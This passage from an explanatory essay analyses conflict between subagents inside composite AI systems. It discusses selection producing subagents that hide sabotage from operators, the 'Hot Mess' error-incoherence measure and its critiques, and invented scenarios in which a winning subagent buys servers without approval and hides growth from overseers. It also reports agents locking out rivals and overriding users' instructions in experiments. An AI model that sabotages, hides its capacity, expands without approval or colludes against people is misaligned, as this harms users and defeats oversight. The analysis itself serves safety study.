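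Selection within a composite could work more like breeding, if the operators choose which instances to keep, or more like life in the wild, if the winner of an internal fight decides whose copies run next. Operators can select only for what they can see. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars emitted less during official tests than on the road. Removing every visible saboteur may therefore leave operators with subagents that are better at hiding sabotage.

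However, the argument depends on several rounds of copying or replacement, and a single fight provides only one. It also depends on subagents differing in ruthlessness, and instances of the same model may not. The winner needn't be especially capable either, since heavy sabotage in Münster's model can let one of the least able contestants win. A ruthless but incompetent winner might be less dangerous than the subagents it defeated.

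### Erratic failures and divided systems

A composite busy with internal conflict might fail erratically instead of pursuing one harmful plan. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which of these kinds of failure people should expect from advanced AI. They put each question to a model at least 30 times in most of their tests. If the model makes the same mistake every time, its error comes from bias. If its answers vary from one attempt to the next, the error comes from variance. They then calculated what fraction of the error came from variance:

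error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means that every error is consistent, and a value of 1 means that none is.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. Longer attempts were again more incoherent, although about as accurate as shorter ones.

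Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs' failures at complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that this technical measure is easy to confuse with incoherence in the ordinary sense, and that the results don't justify predictions about future AI. The measure can mislead because it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. For example, a hypothetical model with a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 has an error-incoherence of 25%, while a better model with values of 0.02 and 0.06 has an error-incoherence of 75%.

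*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested. According to *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the Hot Mess paper's measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

A divided system could produce a further kind. Suppose people want an outcome of 0, one subagent always pushes it to +10, and another always pushes it to −10. Whichever subagent controls the composite gets its way, with these results:

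| Who controls the composite | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each subagent half the time | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| The first subagent three quarters of the time | 25 | 75 | 75% |
| The first subagent all the time | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The total error is 100 in every row. In the first row the composite looks completely erratic, although each subagent consistently pursues its own wrong goal. An overseer might dismiss the results as noise until one subagent won and the composite suddenly looked like a single agent with a misaligned goal.

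Hägele and colleagues didn't study composites, so this only illustrates what their measure can and can't detect. They found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers, without reducing bias. Averaging would help in the first row if the outcomes were numbers, but if the first subagent deletes a database on Monday and the second restores an outdated copy on Tuesday, nobody can average the two actions. They also warn that bias could come to dominate in more capable models if developers train them towards a badly specified goal.

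### A winner that expands

Internal sabotage can also lead to outside expansion. In the earlier example, a subagent vetoed the purchase of a profitable server to protect its own share, which also kept the composite smaller. A rival that disables this subagent can then buy the server without anyone's approval.

The figures below are invented, and people can stop half the harm at every stage.

| Stage | Chance of harmful action | Harm the composite could do | Expected harm |
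|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conflict | 2% | 1,000 | 10 |
| During the conflict | 2% | 500 | 5 |
| After one subagent wins | 6% | 500 | 15 |
| After the winner expands | 6% | 3,000 | 90 |

An operator who checked only during the conflict would think the conflict had made the composite safer. The chance of harmful action rises in the third row because the winner no longer needs anyone's agreement. If the winner had good aims, the chance would fall instead, and the later expansion might be harmless.

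The lockouts in the backend experiment support only the first part of this sequence. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take such forceful action more quickly, but the winners in the experiment had little reason to expand.

### Expansion that pays for the conflict

Outside resources can also keep an internal conflict going. Subagents that fight with a fixed stock of resources eventually run short, which limits the conflict. If they can bring in more, it may continue for much longer. In the queue experiment, agents sent up to 30 requests a second. An agent with ten rented servers could presumably send 300, and its rivals would have reason to rent servers too.

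If a composite took outside resources and its subagents used them to fight each other, people outside it would lose those resources and get nothing in return. They might also misjudge how powerful the composite had become. For example, if it gained 50 units of compute and its subagents used all 50 on fighting, its output wouldn't change, and an overseer who looked only at output would see no growth. A truce could then free all 50 units at once.

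### Truces that leave people out

Whether that would be good for people depends on what the subagents do with the extra capacity. Cooperation among agents harmed outsiders in both Anthropic's pricing game and the Hugging Face attack. Hendrycks warns that helping AIs to cooperate would be catastrophic if they colluded against humans.

In several of the Mythos 5 episodes, agents kept a promise that put them at a disadvantage, without any outside enforcement. After the performance tournament, for example, the agents working in Go and TypeScript let the one working in Rust keep the backend. Harmful alliances between subagents might therefore hold even if, as Ngo worries, nothing enforces their promises. The agents in the tournament were copies of the same model, though, so such promises might be less reliable in a team of different models.

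By doing so, the losing agents set aside their users' instructions. Some users were bound to be disappointed, but the agents had no authority to choose which ones. A company might prefer a slower language because its engineers already know it, and a performance test would not measure that familiarity.

Other agents stopped fighting and asked a person to decide, which left the choice with the people it affected. Anthropic counted both kinds of ending as truces, so the 98% figure for Mythos 5 doesn't show how often people got to choose the language.
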